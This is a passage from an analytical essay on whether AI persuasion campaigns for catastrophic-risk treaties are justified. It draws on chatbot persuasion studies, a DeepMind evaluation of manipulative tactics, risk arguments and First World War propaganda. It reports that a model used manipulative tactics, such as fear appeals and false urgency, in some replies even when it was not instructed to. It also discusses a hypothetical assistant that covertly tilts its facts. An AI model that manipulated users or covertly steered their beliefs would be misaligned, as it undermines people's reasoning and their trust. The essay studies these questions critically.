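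This looks like rational persuasion, since the AI gave people evidence that bore on their own reasons, and they could reject it. Klenk's test is harder to apply, because the researchers instructed the model to persuade people very effectively but also to help them reflect on their beliefs. The result depends on whether the researchers would have used flattery if it had worked better than facts.

Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at Cambridge, questioned in *The Guardian* whether people would talk to such a chatbot of their own accord, whether an anonymous human might do just as well, and whether some of the effect came from the AI's empathy and affirmation. Later experiments answered some of these questions. In *Just the Facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the AI's instructions and found that the effect survived most changes, but not an instruction to persuade without factual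 evidence. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found similar effects when participants believed they were talking to a person. The effect therefore seems to have come mostly from facts. It remains unclear whether believers would seek out the conversation, since the researchers paid everyone who took part.

The same technique could also spread conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure of with an AI. An AI without its usual safeguards raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and people rated it more highly when it argued for the conspiracy. But instructing it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to raise belief.

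A rule of accuracy therefore gives some protection on questions where nearly all the evidence supports one side, but less on a question like the treaty, where each side can make many true statements in its favor.

### Choosing among truths

Suppose a system stores thousands of true statements about the technology and the treaty. It uses information about each listener to predict which statements will move that person most, and presents only those. A nurse hears about overwhelmed hospitals, and a retired soldier hears about arms control agreements that held.

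There is a good case for calling this persuasion. The listener gets genuine reasons, can check each of them and changes their mind because of them, which is enough to meet Mitchell and Douglas's definition. McKenna argues that someone who changes their view after hearing good arguments from a chatbot is responding to new evidence, and it is hard to see anything irrational in that. Everyone who argues also has to choose which reasons to give. A patient would be worse off if her doctor recited the whole medical literature.

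The case for calling this manipulation starts from the listener's false belief about how the facts were selected. Suppose that 1,000 facts bear on the treaty, half of them favourable and half unfavourable, and that the system shows a listener 20, all favourable. A random draw would produce that result less than once in a million tries, so a listener who takes the 20 for a fair sample will conclude that the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side. The facts are true and the inference is sound, but the assumption that the sample is fair is false. A listener who knows that an advocate chose the facts can judge each one on its strength and ignore how many there are, because an advocate for the other side could also have found 20. Users of the labelled adviser know that the facts were chosen this way, but users of the tilted assistant do not.

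Disclosure does not answer Klenk's objection that the system chooses facts for their effect. It also does not answer the philosopher Claudia Mills, who writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers". The doctor also chooses facts to suit the patient, but she chooses those that matter most to the patient's decision. The system would choose a trivial fact over an important one if the trivial one would persuade the listener more. Both methods often select the same facts, so the practice is hard to judge from a transcript.

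Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes stricter standards for AI than people ordinarily apply to each other. On this proposal, an AI's statement is deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe under better conditions, roughly with the relevant information and enough time to think. An AI that presents only the favourable facts about a treaty could therefore be deceptive even if everything it says is true. A sponsor could test for this by showing some of the listeners the unfavourable facts afterwards and counting how many still supported the treaty. If support collapsed, the omission had misled them, but if most still supported the treaty, it had saved them time.

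On balance, an openly one-sided case made of true and important facts is persuasion, much like a barrister's speech. If a system instead picks facts by their predicted effect on each listener, and the listener believes its answers are a fair summary, that is closer to manipulation, even if the facts are accurate.

### Measuring manipulation in models

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested the model Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation in conversations about public policy, investments and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. In their view, this wrongs people even when it fails to change their minds, so they counted manipulative behaviour and changes of mind separately.

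Some participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers had told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that also favoured one side. In the policy conversations, another AI model checked every reply for eight tactics. These tactics, taken from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), included appeals to fear or guilt, maligning other groups, pressure to conform and false urgency.

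The model used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers asked for them, and in 8.8% when they did not. A sponsor who only gives a chatbot a goal may therefore get some manipulation without wanting it. On policy questions, both versions did better than the cards at changing minds, with no measurable difference between the two. However, explicit instructions to manipulate made the model more effective on one measure in the investment conversations and one in the health conversations.

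Akbulut and colleagues found that people changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned other groups or sowed doubt about the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, not corrected for the number of comparisons. The model may have appealed to fear mostly with people who were already resisting it, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

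A count of tactics is also an incomplete measure of manipulation. Klenk argues that wording alone does not show whether a statement is manipulative, since "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. The tilted assistant could score close to zero because it needs none of the eight tactics. An honest warning about an engineered pandemic will frighten some readers, and a crude count might include it as an appeal to fear.

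### Between alarm and dismissal

McKenna takes a position between people who expect AI to become irresistibly persuasive, with the philosopher Luciano Floridi as his example, and people who think it adds little to existing propaganda. McKenna replies to Floridi that people naturally watch for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy, which may limit how far anyone can persuade them. McKenna also doubts that AI will ever be much better than humans at persuading people. Chatbots have since beaten champion debaters in written conversations, which makes that doubt look weaker, but the absence of visible effects on national opinion still supports it.

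McKenna's main worry is that the few companies that can build the leading AI systems could tip the balance of arguments on almost any issue. They could do this even with honest arguments and good intentions, and regardless of how persuasive any single conversation is. People rely on each other for a supply of arguments, which McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments", and they think well about a public question only if they come across a reasonable sample from each side. Producing a good argument used to take time and effort, which limited how much of the supply anyone could provide. An operator with a capable AI can now produce arguments in enormous numbers.

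This worry applies even to campaigns that are not manipulative on any account of manipulation. Suppose the labelled adviser holds a million conversations and gives only sound reasons in each, while the treaty's opponents have a website and some volunteers. The adviser has tricked no one, but the public has heard far more of one case than the other. Opponents could train a small open model to argue back, but it would be harder to match the audience of a company whose chatbot people already use every day.

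McKenna also doubts that ethical rules for persuasive AI would end the argument. Suppose a rule allowed its use only for conclusions that are true. If a health authority then used a chatbot to promote a new vaccine, people who distrusted the vaccine would deny that the rule permitted it, and the dispute over the vaccine would continue as a dispute over the rule. Anyone who thinks the sponsors of a treaty campaign exaggerate the danger would object in the same way. Both sides could accept rules only if they concerned things both can check, such as who runs the chatbot, what its instructions are and which objections it leaves out.

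## The argument from catastrophe

A sponsor might concede that a campaign is manipulative and still think it right to run it, because the alternative could be the end of civilisation. The case for doing so has six premises:

1. A catastrophe is grave enough, and likely enough, to demand action.
2. Only coordinated action by many states can make it much less likely.
3. Public attitudes are what blocks that coordination.
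4. An AI persuasion campaign would shift those attitudes enough to matter.
5. No acceptable alternative would shift them in time.
6. Averting the catastrophe outweighs the wrong that the campaign does.

Anyone who accepts all six premises should accept the campaign. The case for the labelled adviser hardly depends on the sixth, because the adviser tricks nobody, but the case for the undisclosed messengers does. The first five are factual claims that must all be true. A sponsor who is 80% sure of each, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only about 33% sure that all five are true.

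### How likely a catastrophe is

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

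The first premise does not need a high probability. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of losing 15% of them means 12 million expected deaths. Bostrom treats his hypothesis as an open question but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe range from negligible to near certainty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

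The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the sceptics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations change slowly even when models improve quickly. They think familiar tools such as audits and monitoring can keep people in charge. They regard a catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative, and warn that drastic measures against it could do harm by concentrating power. AI has advanced quickly since they wrote, but their argument depends more on how institutions adopt and control technology than on a limit to what AI can do.

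Neither camp has a track record on superintelligence, because nobody has built it yet. The researchers in the survey know how to build AI, but that does not make them good at forecasting its effects. The company leaders who backed a slowdown in September 2026 may gain from rules that hold back their rivals. The sceptics need to be very confident to dismiss the danger, since even a 5% chance of extinction would be intolerable in any other industry. The first premise is therefore reasonable, but a campaign that presented the danger as settled would hide a real dispute.

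### Changing what people want

The second premise is easiest to doubt for pandemics. Good vaccines, masks and ventilation would protect a country even if its neighbours agreed to nothing. But these defences would have to be cheap and widely available before anyone released a pathogen, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. With advanced AI, the difficulty is the race between states described in the first section. Bostrom agrees that one state's caution may not help much when its rivals have strong incentives to use a dangerous technology.

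He considers four general ways to make a vulnerable world safe: holding back the technology, changing people's motives, much more effective policing, and global governance. He calls changing people's motives "preference modification", and a persuasion campaign is one way to attempt it. How much it could achieve depends on who can cause the disaster.

If a new technology let ordinary people cause mass death, a few would use it even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls this group the apocalyptic residual, and he guesses that halving it would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation. It might take one or many thousands, and Bostrom suggests treating each factor of ten in that range as about equally likely. Halving the group then averts disaster only if the number required lies between the group's new size and its old one.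 On a logarithmic scale, that gap covers about 0.3 of a factor of ten. Halving therefore removes about 10% of the risk if the uncertainty spans three factors of ten, and about 5% if it spans six.

Greater altruism would also help only in a narrow range of cases when ordinary people do the damage for ordinary gain. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their annual income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. He suspects that a gain of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If a huge increase in altruism doubled the gain people would forgo, from 1% of income to 2%, someone earning $40,000 a year would give up $800 instead of $400. This would avert disaster only if the action offered a gain of between 1% and 2%. People would have turned down a smaller gain anyway, and too many would still accept a larger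 one.

Preference modification looks more promising when only a few states have the dangerous technology. Bostrom writes that a weapon rewarding whoever struck first would be much less alarming if the states concerned regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing the attitudes of even a few powerful states could therefore help a great deal, though he thinks it would be difficult. He concludes that preference modification could usefully supplement other measures but would offer "only very partial protection" unless human nature were re-engineered.

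A treaty campaign is closest to this last case. It also avoids the problem in the income example, because it doesn't have to persuade people to refuse a 3% gain themselves, only to support a rule that stops everyone from taking it. A fishing crew that would overfish without limits may still vote for quotas. Enforcing the treaty then provides the protection, and public opinion matters only if it is what prevents states from agreeing to one.

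### Whether voters are the obstacle

American polls from 2026 give the third premise little support. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports on a September survey by the AP-NORC polling centre, in which 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same month, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the same poll, 30% said AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% said the companies should slow down.

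Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing America's lead. An older poll by America's New Majority Project asked people to consider the threat of China leading the world in AI. This increased support for developing AI as quickly as possible, but only to 33%.

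People can want restraint on AI without wanting a particular treaty. For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies, and most pairs included the strongest objection to each policy. The voters preferred mandatory safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

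Other polls appear to show more support for a ban. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports on a bill that would also prohibit superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a survey in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Many voters may accept a ban when it is the only proposal offered but prefer safeguards when given the choice. A sponsor who wants a ban therefore has more persuading to do than one who wants safety tests.

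This support had not produced a federal AI law by the end of October 2026, as Mousicos notes. Support was already high in 2025, when 73% of respondents to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, wanted AI development to be slow and heavily regulated (*Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. In Putnam's terms, the American win-set may already include a treaty that the country's leaders do not want to negotiate.

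Public distrust of the other side is a more plausible obstacle. In the New Majority poll, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. But that distrust may be justified, and workable inspections would address it better than a chatbot could.

A defender of the third premise could reply that these opinions are widespread but weakly held, since people may tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then vote on the cost of living. According to Labow, 39% of adults think neither party can be trusted to handle AI well, so even voters who care about it may not know whom to support. The polls also cover only one country, and a treaty needs other countries to join. Opinion about another technology, such as the tools for engineering a pathogen, could be quite different.

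If the problem is instead that sympathetic voters do not act, the campaign must mobilise people who already agree. In the petition experiments, facts were least effective at this, and a mixture that included emotional appeals was most effective. Defending the third premise in this way therefore pushes the sponsor towards the methods that are hardest to justify.

### Too weak or too strong

Some of the people most worried about extinction doubt the fourth premise. Their argument concerns the "pivotal act", a single large action that would move humanity from a dangerous path onto a safer one. Yudkowsky holds that no such act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work. One act he considers too weak is releasing GPT-4 on Twitter to improve public debate by giving scientifically literate arguments about everything. He thinks this would be "cool" but, unlike burning all GPUs (the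 chips that AI systems run on), would not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agrees that no weak act would be enough, but objects to a single institution doing something so drastic. If a laboratory intended to burn everyone else's chips, its rivals would become more desperate to act first. The laboratory would also need employees willing to violate other people's property and other countries' borders. Critch prefers a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each make part of the change. One example is an "AI immune system", with far more secure networks, and devices that could shut down machines running rogue AI. Different institutions would design, build and install the parts.

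Yudkowsky replied that this proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the example of burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary".

Yudkowsky's objection to improving public debate is strongest if the debate itself has to stop the rival laboratory. A treaty campaign would work through governments, which can close laboratories, so even a small effect could decide a close ratification vote. But his reply to Critch is a problem for the campaign, because voters who have come to support "safe AI" have not necessarily agreed to whatever inspectors might do in a country that refuses them entry.

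The distinction between pivotal acts and pivotal processes also separates the four cases. The labelled adviser can be part of a pivotal process, in which it makes one agency's case while parties, companies and campaign groups make theirs. A developer who tries to settle the question by tilting a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users comes closer to a pivotal act. If other developers and foreign governments found out, they might well respond with campaigns of their own.

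Greater persuasive power would not remove the difficulty. Future systems might be able to overturn a large, settled majority, but that ability would itself be dangerous, because the next operator might use it for a much worse purpose than securing a treaty.

The fifth premise adds a deadline. A sponsor who expects superintelligence within two years may think there is no time for the alternatives compared in a later section. On present evidence, though, open conversation has moved opinion further than covert steering, so urgency does not favour secrecy. A short deadline also leaves less time to discover that the campaign was a mistake.

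### When the diagnosis may be wrong

In the sixth premise, the sponsor weighs the catastrophe against the wrong done to voters. The sponsor assumes that the campaign makes the catastrophe less likely, but it could make it more likely. A treaty might restrain careful developers while a careless one carried on in secret. If voters discovered that a sponsor had deceived them, they might ignore accurate warnings for years.

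Let q be the probability that the sponsor's diagnosis is right, meaning that the danger is real, the treaty would reduce it and public opinion is in the way. If the diagnosis is right, the campaign lowers the probability of catastrophe by d. If it is wrong, the campaign raises it by e. The campaign reduces the risk on average only if

qd > (1 − q)e, which is the same as q > e / (d + e).

The size of the catastrophe does not affect this condition, because multiplying both sides by the number of deaths does not change which is larger. Suppose that the campaign would lower the risk by one percentage point if the diagnosis is right and raise it by two points if it is wrong. The diagnosis must then have more than a two-thirds chance of being right for the campaign to reduce the risk on average. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the campaign would on average save a million lives when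 that chance is 70% and cause two million additional deaths when it is 60%.

Larger stakes make a persuasion campaign more valuable if its sponsor is reliable and more destructive if the sponsor is unreliable, so they do not justify acting on poor evidence.

This reasoning assumes that a mistaken campaign makes the same catastrophe more likely. A sponsor may reply that if the danger is imaginary, a mistaken treaty would only slow economic growth. In that case the stakes do matter, and even a low probability of being right could justify the treaty. This is a fair defence of a light agreement, such as one that requires safety tests. It is less convincing for a treaty that needs intrusive policing of the whole world, because such policing could lead to a permanent totalitarian regime, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom argues that protecting a vulnerable world in general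 would require much stronger policing and global governance. But he says almost nothing about their possible downsides, and stresses that a full evaluation would have to include them.

Sponsors also have trouble estimating their own reliability. Persuading people doesn't show that a sponsor is right, since chatbots persuade about as well with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Open argument is a better check because critics can find mistakes before a treaty is signed. A covert sponsor may have reasons for secrecy (see the section on transparency), but secrecy removes much of this chance.

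### Ten well-meaning actors

The chance of a mistake grows when several actors could each run a campaign. Suppose ten governments, companies and foundations are each considering a campaign that would do harm, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. The probability that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them launches the campaign.

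Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can arise even if everyone is acting for the common good and nobody's estimates are biased, because the most optimistic actor decides for everybody. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated the prize's value.

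The 65% figure depends on the actors making their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same forecast, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the figure would be closer to 10%. However, AI makes campaigns cheaper, so more actors could run one. With 20 independent actors, the chance of a harmful campaign rises to 88%.

The curse can also block good initiatives. If a treaty takes effect only when ten states all ratify it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, a good treaty will fail 65% of the time. A sponsor could cite this as a reason to campaign in the holdout state. But the sponsor could make the same kind of error in deciding to campaign.

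Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors become reluctant enough to act alone, or to block others alone, that the group's bias disappears. They can share their evidence, or defer to a vote or an existing law. An actor who cannot consult the others can ask how good the initiative would look if everyone else had judged it bad. In one version of the model with four actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate of the initiative's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. If a developer wants to tilt its assistant but notices that equally worried rivals have declined to tilt theirs, it should take that as evidence against the plan.

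It is less clear who should have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues mention both the actors able to carry out the initiative and everyone it would affect. A persuasion campaign affects the whole public, and asking the public beforehand would require the open debate that a covert sponsor wants to avoid.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that lone dissenters have often done great good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. The paper argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that a principle of conformity would add to it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm, but suspect people remember the successes better than the failures.

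Even so, Ellsberg is a poor model for covert persuasion. He gave the public documents that the government had withheld, so that people could judge the war for themselves. A sponsor who pays undisclosed messengers withholds information that their followers need to judge the message. Ellsberg's example would better support an employee who leaked a company's evidence that its AI was dangerous.

### Whether large stakes could justify anything

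This argument may justify too much, even when the sponsor has good evidence. If eight billion lives are at stake, cutting the risk by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. That seems enough to outweigh the harm of bribing a senator or jailing a critic. If the calculation also includes all the people who would never be born because of extinction, it could justify almost any abuse.

Part of the reply is that nobody could know the effect of such an act so precisely. Bribing the senator might lower the risk by one in a million, or raise it by two in a million if the bribe came to light and wrecked the treaty. With effects this small, a slight error in the estimate can turn an expected benefit into an expected harm. Large stakes can therefore support drastic action only when good evidence shows whether it will raise or lower the risk, and such evidence is rare in politics. Someone who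 consistently judges acts by their outcomes would still have to approve of the bribe in the rare case where the evidence was good enough.

Opponents of the treaty could also use the argument. Someone who believes that falling behind China would lead to permanent tyranny could adopt the same six premises and run a covert campaign against any slowdown. Both sponsors might be sincere, and their campaigns might cancel out, leaving the treaty no closer and the public deceived by both. Allowing only the sponsor who is right to act would not solve this, because each believes they are right. Anyone who proposes an exception for catastrophic risk has to ask what would happen if everyone with a sincere fear relied on it.

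Some moral philosophers reject this kind of weighing except in extreme cases. They hold that people have rights that ordinary benefits cannot override but that may give way to prevent a disaster. A voter's right not to be deceived would rule out a covert campaign for a tax reform, but might give way if a lie were the only way to stop a plague expected next week. If the exception depended only on the size of the disaster, every catastrophic risk would qualify, however remote, and the exception could justify any abuse. It must therefore also depend on how likely and how close the disaster is, and on whether anything else would prevent it. The doctrine of supreme emergency, which philosophers developed for war, sets similar conditions.

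## Emergency and the record of wartime propaganda

The doctrine of supreme emergency holds that a political community may break a rule it should otherwise never break if nothing else will save it from disaster. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) requires the danger to be both imminent and of "an unusual and horrifying kind". The doctrine would therefore not justify deliberately harming innocent people to stop an enemy that is about to seize a border province, because that danger is not horrifying enough, or to stop a murderous regime that is still years away from being able to attack. Even when a danger meets both conditions, such harm is justified only while no other way of resisting remains.

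Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities, which began late in 1940, after Germany had conquered France. British bombers could fly effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that of the planes that managed to attack their target, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of it, so the bombers could not aim at anything smaller than a fairly large city. Walzer describes the decision as a wager of a definite crime against an immeasurable evil, a Nazi victory, and thinks the British were right to make it. But he thinks the emergency had passed by the summer of 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were both in the war. The raids continued and grew, and most of the roughly 300,000 Germans they killed died after that summer.

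A smaller wrong should need a smaller danger to excuse it, so a campaign's sponsor might argue that if an emergency can justify killing civilians, it can also justify misleading voters. But people who have been misled may be unable to tell whether the emergency is real or has ended. Walzer cites surveys from as late as 1944 in which the overwhelming majority of British people believed that the raids aimed only at military targets, so they could hardly demand an end to a policy they did not know their government had.

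### Dangers that last for years

Walzer's doctrine of supreme emergency had a human enemy in mind, and Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, asks whether it could cover threats that nobody intends. In Sandin's example, a farming people unknowingly incubate a deadly flu, and outsiders can stop it only by isolating them or force-feeding them drugs whose side effects are sometimes lethal. Sandin thinks a version of the doctrine could cover such a case, but doubts that the doctrine is defensible even in war. In a crisis, people are especially bad at judging whether a drastic measure will do more harm than it prevents.

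A danger that may last for decades is even harder to call an emergency. The same dispute has arisen over climate change. In *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* (2025), Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace reject authoritarian responses and argue that democracies perform better. They regard climate change as urgent and dangerous but neither sudden nor temporary, so governments have time to pass laws. In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (2025), Mittiga replies with the example of an asteroid that will probably hit Earth by the end of the century unless many countries start work now and continue for decades. That seems to be an emergency even though the impact is far off. Mittiga would still allow special powers only if they were necessary, proportionate and reasonably likely to work.

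Walzer himself relaxes the requirement of imminence when discussing whether a state may strike first. He instead requires a "sufficient threat", which combines an evident intention to injure, active preparation, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. AI developers are actively preparing to build more powerful systems, but they do not intend to injure anyone. The condition about the risk of waiting is the one that carries over to AI.

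The added risk of trying open argument first can be estimated. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening in any given year. Over ten years the chance is about 18%, but in any single month it is less than 0.2%, so the danger never looks imminent. A sponsor who spends six months on open argument before resorting to deception adds at most one percentage point of risk, and that much only if deception could remove the danger at once. That is a serious increase when a billion lives are at stake. But deception would have to work much better than open argument to be worth it, and the experiments with chatbots give no reason to expect that.

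The calculation changes if the danger has a point of no return. A laboratory might be weeks from training a system that could escape human control, after which no treaty would help. The last chance to act would then be imminent even if the harm was not. This is a sensible way to adapt Walzer's test, but a sponsor could abuse it by announcing every year that this year is the last chance. Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether a society's enemies could use the doctrine too. A defensible version would therefore need evidence of the deadline, and people outside the campaign would have to be able to check it. A steady risk with no known deadline is a reason to legislate quickly, but not to suspend the rules.

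### Dirty hands

Someone who breaks a rule in a real emergency may still have done wrong. In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) calls this the problem of dirty hands. He imagines a good candidate who can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest local party boss. Walzer wants the candidate to make the deal and to know that he is guilty, because the rule against corruption still applies after he has overridden it.

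A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would reply that the candidate did nothing wrong if the deal was the best choice, and that his guilt is at most a useful feeling that makes him careful. Walzer objects that people are unlikely to go on feeling guilty once they are convinced they are innocent, so those who accepted the utilitarian's explanation would lose the useful feeling.

Walzer also distrusts leaders who announce how much they suffer for their decisions, since they set their own penalty, and he prefers a penalty that other people can see. The British government gave peerages to other wartime leaders but not to Arthur Harris, who had commanded the bombers, and Walzer treats this as a way of acknowledging that the bombing was wrong. By this standard, a sponsor who deceived voters to win a treaty would have to confess afterwards and accept punishment. But confessing might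 destroy support for the treaty, so the sponsor would have a strong reason never to do it.

### Britain's unofficial authors

In 1914 the British government set up an office at Wellington House in London to influence opinion abroad. According to a history by M. L. Sanders, quoted in *What Was Going On at Wellington House* (Roads to the Great War, 2019), the office had no peacetime precedent, and the cabinet accepted it only for the duration of the war. A major aim was to bring the United States into the war (*War Propaganda Bureau*, 1914-1918-online). Britain had also cut Germany's telegraph cables to America, so less of the German side reached American newspapers.

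By February 1916 Wellington House had published seven million copies of books, pamphlets and other material, not counting leaflets. According to 1914-1918-online, Wellington House distributed them through unofficial sources that hid the government's involvement. Commercial publishers put their names on the books, and famous novelists wrote some of them. Gilbert Parker, a novelist and member of Parliament, sent material to prominent Americans as if he were a private correspondent. These writers resembled the undisclosed messengers, although many sincerely believed in the British cause.

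The most influential publication was the Bryce Report of May 1915, on German atrocities in Belgium. James Bryce, who chaired the committee, was a respected scholar and a former ambassador to Washington. The report drew on about 1,200 statements, mostly from Belgian refugees, and disclosed that the witnesses had not given evidence under oath. The committee did not question the witnesses itself, although one member, Harold Cox, wanted to. The report repeated lurid stories of mutilated women and children that later historians could not confirm.

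The central accusation, that German troops had deliberately killed civilians, was true. In *German Atrocities, 1914* (2001), John Horne and Alan Kramer count more than 6,400 such killings in Belgium and France in the first months of the war. A shorter report limited to well-supported killings would still have been damning.

The campaign's effect is hard to isolate. The report came out five days after a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing 128 Americans, and the United States still stayed out of the war for almost two years. It entered in April 1917, after Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare and proposed an alliance to Mexico in a telegram that British intelligence intercepted. Some Americans suspected the telegram was forged until the German foreign minister admitted it was genuine. Wellington House probably strengthened sympathy for Britain among educated Americans,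 but Germany's actions better explain when the United States entered the war.

### Seventy-five thousand speakers

A week after the United States declared war, President Wilson created the Committee on Public Information, under the journalist George Creel, to unite a divided country behind the war. Unlike Wellington House, it was openly official. It issued posters, films, news releases and pamphlets, and organised the Four Minute Men, volunteers who gave short talks in cinemas while projectionists changed the reels. In *How We Advertised America* (1920), Creel counted 75,000 speakers and 755,190 speeches. The committee supplied themes and sample speeches, and the volunteers spoke to their own neighbours. This was an early attempt to spread a centrally controlled message through people the audience knew, though each speaker still had to agree to speak.

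Creel insisted that the committee relied on facts. Its worst failure was a 1918 pamphlet based on the Sisson documents, which purported to prove that the Bolshevik leaders were German agents. Two American historians vouched for most of the documents, but the diplomat and historian George Kennan showed in 1956 that they were forgeries. Creel's staff seem to have believed them, which suggests that a campaign can mislead the public even when its sponsors are sincere. Wartime officials wanted the documents to be genuine, and even the experts they consulted were under pressure to help.

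The committee also worked alongside censorship. Under the Espionage Act of 1917 and the Sedition Act of 1918, the government prosecuted about 2,000 people, including the socialist leader Eugene Debs, who received a ten-year sentence for a speech. One of the committee's advertisements urged readers to report anyone who spread pessimistic stories or called for peace. A cinema audience knew who had sent the speaker, but a pacifist who replied risked arrest. The labelled adviser could likewise disclose its sponsor and still be unfair if its opponents were not free to reply.

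Nobody can say how much of the country's enthusiasm for the war the committee created, because the draft, the war news and the fear of prosecution also encouraged it. The committee did help raise hopes that the peace could not satisfy. Creel recalled Wilson telling him, on the voyage to the peace conference, that he foresaw "a tragedy of disappointment". The Senate later rejected the Treaty of Versailles. It had other reasons, including Wilson's refusal to compromise, but a public that had heard so much about a war to end wars had reason to be disappointed.

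### Exposed stories and later disbelief

Much of the wartime persuasion came to light after the war. Parker had described his American work in a magazine as early as 1918. Harold Lasswell, a political scientist, analysed the methods of all sides in *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927) and summarised one rule for arousing hatred as "if at first they do not enrage, use an atrocity". Arthur Ponsonby, a British politician who had opposed the war, collected false stories in *Falsehood in War-Time* (1928). Edward Bernays, who had worked for Creel's committee, adapted its methods to peacetime publicity.

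Ponsonby's book was persuasive but not always reliable. Its famous series of newspaper quotations about church bells in Antwerp, each more extreme than the last, seems to have been a wartime invention. By treating atrocity stories mainly as lies, such books also encouraged readers to forget the thousands of civilians German troops really had killed. Fox's *The Global Use of Propaganda during the First World War* traces the legacy of atrocity propaganda into the interwar years and beyond.

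Historians often say that this legacy made people less willing to believe true reports of the Holocaust. The most direct evidence concerns a 1917 story that Germany was boiling down its soldiers' corpses for fat. British newspapers spread it widely, and in 1925 the British foreign secretary accepted a German statement that it was baseless. In August 1943, Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, wrote that reports of gas chambers reminded him of that story. He advised against publicly endorsing them, and the British and American governments removed a reference to gas chambers from a declaration on German crimes in Poland. His comparison shows that the old falsehood affected how he treated true reports, and it probably also affected what the two governments said.

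The evidence about the wider public is weaker. When Gallup asked Americans in January 1943 about reports that two million Jews had been killed, 47% believed them, 29% thought they were only a rumour and the rest had no opinion. Gallup did not ask why people doubted the reports. Antisemitism, the unprecedented scale of the crime and newspapers' placement of the story on inside pages could all have contributed to the doubt. By late 1944 about three quarters of Americans believed that the Germans had murdered many people in concentration camps, though most greatly underestimated the number. The loss of credibility was therefore real but not permanent, and nobody has measured its size.

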